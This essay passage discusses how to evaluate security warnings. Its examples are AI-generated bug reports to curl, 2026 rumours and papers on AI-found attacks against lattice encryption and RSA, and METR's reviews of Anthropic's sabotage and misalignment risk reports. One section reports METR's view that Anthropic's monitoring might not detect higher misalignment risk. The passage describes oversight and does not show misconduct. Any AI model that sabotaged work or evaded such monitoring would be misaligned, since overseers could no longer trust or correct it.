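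In July 2025 Stenberg estimated that about 20% of that year's reports were "AI slop" and that only about 5% of all reports described a real vulnerability. By those estimates, most of the reports that failed were not AI slop. Three or four members of the seven-person security team each spent between half an hour and three hours on every report. At those rates, the team spent 30 to 240 working hours on reports for every real vulnerability. In earlier years, when more than 15% of reports were real, the same calculation gives at most 10 to 80 hours.

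Detail alone was a poor guide to a report's quality. In May 2025 someone claimed to have found a way to attack curl's handling of HTTP/3, a newer way of loading web pages, and included debugger output for a function that didn't exist. Stenberg then started asking people whether they had used AI and said he would immediately ban anyone who sent in slop.

That September, the security researcher Joshua Rogers sent curl a long list of possible faults he had found with AI tools. Stenberg was delighted, and the project made about 50 fixes. Most fixed small bugs rather than vulnerabilities, but the maintainers could find the reported faults in the code. Stenberg had objected to reports that wasted the team's time, whether people or AI wrote them.

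curl stopped paying for reports at the end of January 2026, after spending more than $100,000 on 87 confirmed vulnerabilities. Stenberg wanted to remove the incentive to send in careless reports, though this also meant that honest researchers lost their reward. By April he was describing a flood of reports, many of them very good, that took up hours of his day. AI tools had improved in the meantime, so the change in quality doesn't prove that ending the payments worked. It does show the limit of reproducibility as a filter. A maintainer who can reproduce a bug knows that it exists, but still has to work out how dangerous it is and find time to fix it.

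### How a frightening rumour became a limited finding

Most people can't check a theorem, so they need experts to tell them what it means. On 16 November 2026 Anthropic privately sent cryptographers and the US government drafts of its research on lattice cryptography, a type of encryption meant to withstand quantum computers. *AI破解重要加密算法传闻搅动密码学界* (2026), an article in the Chinese science newspaper 科技日报, describes how the news got out. On 25 November the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that AI companies almost certainly had major news about cryptography. Two days later he added that the result he had solid information about posed no imminent threat to any system in use, but that he had also heard countless rumours of other results that might.

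The most popular rumour was that an AI company had broken RSA-2048, a widely used form of encryption that relies on how hard it is to split a 617-digit number into its two prime factors. On 29 November, 21 cryptographers launched the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), whose website listed a "forthcoming" statement. Steve Weis, an Anthropic employee, announced the group on X. He then had to explain that it was independent of Anthropic and that he hadn't meant to hint at anything, according to *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries* (Otto, 2026). The next morning, Germany's cybersecurity agency said it was examining the RSA claim, as *Rumors of an Apocalyptic Cryptography Vulnerability at a Top AI Lab* (Tangermann, 2026) reported.

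Anthropic published four papers that evening, none of them about RSA. Three supported the security of some kinds of lattice encryption. The fourth described a quantum attack on the mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two American encryption standards. Martin (2026) reports in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that about 70% of the browser traffic reaching Cloudflare, a large internet company, already uses ML-KEM.

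A lattice is a regular grid of points, here in hundreds of dimensions. The two standards use lattices with extra algebraic structure, which makes encryption faster but also gives an attacker something to exploit. Each lattice consists of a few components of size *n*. If the number of components stays the same, the new attack takes roughly

*n*^(*c* log₂ *n*) = 2^(*c*(log₂ *n*)²)

steps, where *c* is a constant. Cryptographers had expected the exponent to grow roughly in proportion to *n*, so that doubling *n* from 256 to 512 would double it. In the new attack the exponent rises only from 64*c* to 81*c*, or by about 27%. Designers who hoped to make these lattices much safer by enlarging their components would therefore gain far less than they expected.

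The formula alone doesn't show whether anyone can break ML-KEM, because that depends on *c*. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), published the same day, estimated that attacking even the smallest versions of the standards would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations, a number with 302 digits. That estimate implies a *c* of more than 15 in the simplified formula. Older attacks need far fewer operations and are still far from practical. ML-KEM and ML-DSA reach their higher security levels by adding components while keeping *n* at 256, so the attack's advantage appears only in lattices much larger than those in use.

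The experts could concentrate on these questions because Anthropic had also published its proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. An earlier scare shows how much this helped. In *Quantum Algorithms for Lattice Problems* (2024), the cryptographer Yilei Chen announced a quantum attack that would have threatened lattice encryption much more broadly. Cryptographers studied it for eight days before two of them independently found a mistake in the ninth step that Chen couldn't repair. Lean would have rejected a proof with such a mistake. But it can't check whether the formal theorem matches the description in the paper, or what the theorem means for a web browser. Three independent researchers confirmed Anthropic's theoretical attack to NPR (*Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption*, 2026).

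In *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, a guide from the security company Trail of Bits, Ryan (2026) told organisations already using the standards to do nothing for now, because a rushed change could introduce a mistake that exposed their data. CIRG advised people to keep moving to the new standards, use the highest security level their systems could support and make it easy to replace one type of encryption with another. On 3 December the US standards agency, NIST (2026), said it had assessed the results and remained confident in its standards.

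CIRG reached this answer three days after publication, but the experts had a two-week head start. The secrecy during those two weeks led outsiders who noticed it to spread rumours. CIRG's answer is provisional because the group expects the attack to improve and doesn't know whether it will become practical against the standards.

The panel's independence is also not clear-cut, because one of the members listed by CIRG, Vadim Lyubashevsky of IBM Research, helped design both standards. That gives him a stake in their survival, but also makes him one of the people best able to judge an attack on them. Because the papers are public, a cryptographer who suspects the panel of bias can redo its estimate. CBS News' *Anthropic says unreleased Claude models found theoretical way to crack internet encryption* (2026) kept the word "theoretical", but someone who saw only the headline could easily conclude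 that the encryption protecting their bank account was in danger.

An earlier case suggests that expert review can also lead to quick action. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described an attack on HAWK, a proposed method for signing digital documents. For HAWK-256, the smallest version, the attack cut the estimated work of recovering a key from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸ steps, about 67 million times fewer. According to The Hacker News (2026), the larger versions remained impractical to attack; the estimate for HAWK-512, for example, fell from 2¹⁵⁰ to 2¹⁰⁸. HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme 17 hours after publication, but Qtonic Quantum points out that they had known about the attack since June.

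Both cases involved a rich company whose warnings were bound to attract attention, so they don't show that 21 leading cryptographers would drop their work to examine a stranger's claim.

### The weaknesses that outsiders couldn't check

Some people concluded from the lattice papers that the whole alarm had been unfounded. On 30 November, Gizmodo ran *Anthropic Cryptography Bombshell Revealed to Be ‘Nothingburger’ in a Good Way* (Pearl, 2026), though the article also described the discovery as remarkable for cryptographers. The next day, *Anthropic’s AI encryption scare was a PR stunt. It didn’t break anything* (Walsh, 2026) accused AI companies' employees of knowingly causing harm with vague, ominous statements. Walsh was right that the papers broke neither RSA nor the encryption protecting banks.

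On 2 December, the National Security Agency (NSA) announced that AI companies had told the American government about separate discoveries affecting some encryption already in use. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) collects the reactions. Matthew Prince, the head of Cloudflare, said he had been briefed and wrote, "Assume anything that uses RSA or Elliptic Curve cryptography." British officials confirmed an undisclosed discovery but said it posed no immediate threat. Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed that each had found weaknesses while testing unreleased models.

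| Claim | What was public by 5 December | Who could check it |
|---|---|---|
| AI has found an attack on the mathematics behind ML-KEM | The attack works in theory but is far too slow to break ML-KEM | Anyone able to follow the papers |
| AI has found weaknesses in encryption already in use | Both companies and two governments say so, without details | People the companies or governments have briefed |
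| AI has broken RSA-2048 | Nobody has published an attack or a broken key | Nobody outside, unless someone shows a result |

The lattice papers could refute only claims about lattices. Dismissing every rumour because those papers turned out to be harmless was the same mistake as believing every rumour because one was partly true.

*Has RSA encryption been broken?* (2026), a draft page from the small news outlet America 2.0, used a better method by setting out, on 28 November, the evidence that would change its "low" rating of the rumour. A published method or a statement from an AI company would raise the rating to "mixed", a method checked by outside cryptographers would raise it to "credible", and a repeatable break of full-sized keys would raise it to "confirmed". The statement of 5 December would barely change the rating because it doesn't name RSA.

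People who haven't been briefed still have some evidence about the weaknesses. Anthropic and OpenAI say they are moving their own systems to the new encryption by mid-2027, years earlier than planned. That is expensive and would be an odd way to seek publicity, as the simultaneous DNS patches would have been in 2008. But outsiders have to rely on the companies to say how serious the weaknesses are, and they can't tell whether "no immediate threat" means months or years. They also don't know how many systems the models failed to break. CIRG has asked AI companies to publish what they tried, which systems they failed to break and how much effort they put into each.

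### Reviewers who see the private evidence

A company can also show its private evidence to an outside reviewer who publishes a judgement of it. METR, one of the two groups that analysed the Hugging Face attack, has reviewed Anthropic's evidence in this way several times. Anthropic gave METR both redacted and unredacted drafts for its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), so METR could see what the public would miss. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) also discusses the redactions, along with the quality of the evidence and the reasoning.

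In October 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, there was a low risk of its models causing a catastrophe through misalignment. METR's best guess was that the claim was correct, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do such damage, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

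A doctor could similarly agree that a patient is probably healthy while pointing out that the tests couldn't have detected the disease. A label like "safety theatre" can't convey both judgements. Applied to Anthropic's report, it would have obscured METR's agreement with the conclusion, though quoting only that conclusion would have given Anthropic's evidence too much credit.

Access also mattered. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. But readers can't examine those examples, so they have to trust METR's judgement and trust that Anthropic showed METR everything relevant. A company can also choose not to invite a reviewer back.

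METR deals with part of this problem by saying how much the redactions matter. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions except where noted. Readers can therefore tell whether the redacted material could change the conclusions without seeing it.

There is some evidence that such reviews have an effect. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument about the risks of AI automating research in May, it published an original and an updated review, and expected Anthropic to revise its public report to match the changes METR had anticipated. In its October criticism, METR was also willing to embarrass a company that had given it access. It is much harder to know whether METR's judgements are accurate, because a year without a catastrophe would be likely whether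 the risk was 0.1% or 5%.

### Warnings that give people something to do

A well-supported warning can still fail if people don't know how to respond. Psychologists study this through fear appeals, messages that describe a danger to change what people think or do. Most of the experiments are about health topics such as smoking or cancer screening.

Kim Witte and Mike Allen combined about 100 of these studies in 2000. Stronger fear appeals had slightly larger effects, with correlations of 0.14 for attitudes, 0.11 for intentions and 0.15 for behaviour. Strong warnings worked best when they convinced people that a precaution would help and that they could carry it out. When people doubted this, strong warnings produced the most defensiveness, such as avoiding the subject or deciding the message was manipulative. Calling a security warning "fearmongering" may sometimes be such a reaction, though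 nobody seems to have tested that.

In 2015 Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues combined 248 samples with a total of more than 27,000 people. On average, fear appeals moved attitudes, intentions and behaviour by 0.29 standard deviations compared with a weaker message or none, so a random person who received the fear appeal would score higher than a random person who didn't about 58% of the time. The effect was 0.43 when the message told people they could do something about the danger and 0.21 when it didn't, which correspond to about 62% and 56%.

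The two reviews disagree about warnings that offer no remedy. Witte and Allen thought these could backfire, while Tannenbaum and colleagues found them less effective but still better than nothing on average. The figures of 0.43 and 0.21 come from comparing different studies, which may have differed in other ways. Persuading a company to replace its encryption also differs from persuading someone to book a screening, because the replacement can take years and needs help from suppliers.

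The research supports including a practical step in a warning. The NSA told organisations to speed up the move to new encryption, which a technical manager can start planning without knowing what the weaknesses are. The German agency's announcement that it was examining the RSA claim, as relayed in news reports, gave that manager no step to take. A warning that includes a practical step still needs to be tested, because someone selling a useless product can also offer a clear remedy.

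### Rewriting a warning and a dismissal

During the rumours, a typical warning might have been: "AI is about to break the encryption that protects the internet." An AI company that really could break RSA-2048 might have written this instead:

> Our model can find the prime factors of a 2,048-bit RSA key using only the public key and less than $1 million of ordinary computing. An independent laboratory may send us ten new keys, and we will return the factors of at least eight within 30 days. If we fail, you can treat this claim as false. In the meantime, we suggest listing the systems in which you use RSA and asking your suppliers when they will replace it.

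No company has made this claim. The rewrite has all five parts of a concrete warning, including a test with a success rate and a time limit. The laboratory should make the keys itself so that the company can't choose unusually weak ones. It should use the keys for nothing else, so that breaking them harms nobody.

The test also avoids much of the problem that Kaminsky faced. Finding the factors is hard, but anyone can check them by multiplying them, which reveals nothing about how the company found them. Attackers would still learn that factoring the number is possible, which might encourage them to look for the method. The test also wouldn't work for a weakness that makes RSA easier to break but still far too hard in practice. In that case, the company could demonstrate its method on smaller keys, much as researchers could test the HAWK attack on HAWK-256, a small version of HAWK.

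Walsh's dismissal was that the encryption scare was "a PR stunt". It contained a reasonable complaint, that security staff had to drop other work to investigate vague claims. As an objection that Anthropic could answer, it might read:

By 16 November Anthropic had results that threatened no system in use, but it published nothing about them until 30 November. In the meantime, security teams spent time on rumours about RSA. Anthropic could have saved them much of that work by publishing one sentence saying that the coming papers concerned lattices and required no urgent action.

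Anthropic could reply by pointing to an earlier notice, if there was one, or explain what harm the sentence would have done. It might say that reporters would have asked whether it had found anything else. If it already knew about the weaknesses that it and OpenAI confirmed on 5 December, it couldn't honestly have said no. Security teams could then judge whether that justified two weeks of silence, without settling whether Anthropic also enjoyed the publicity.
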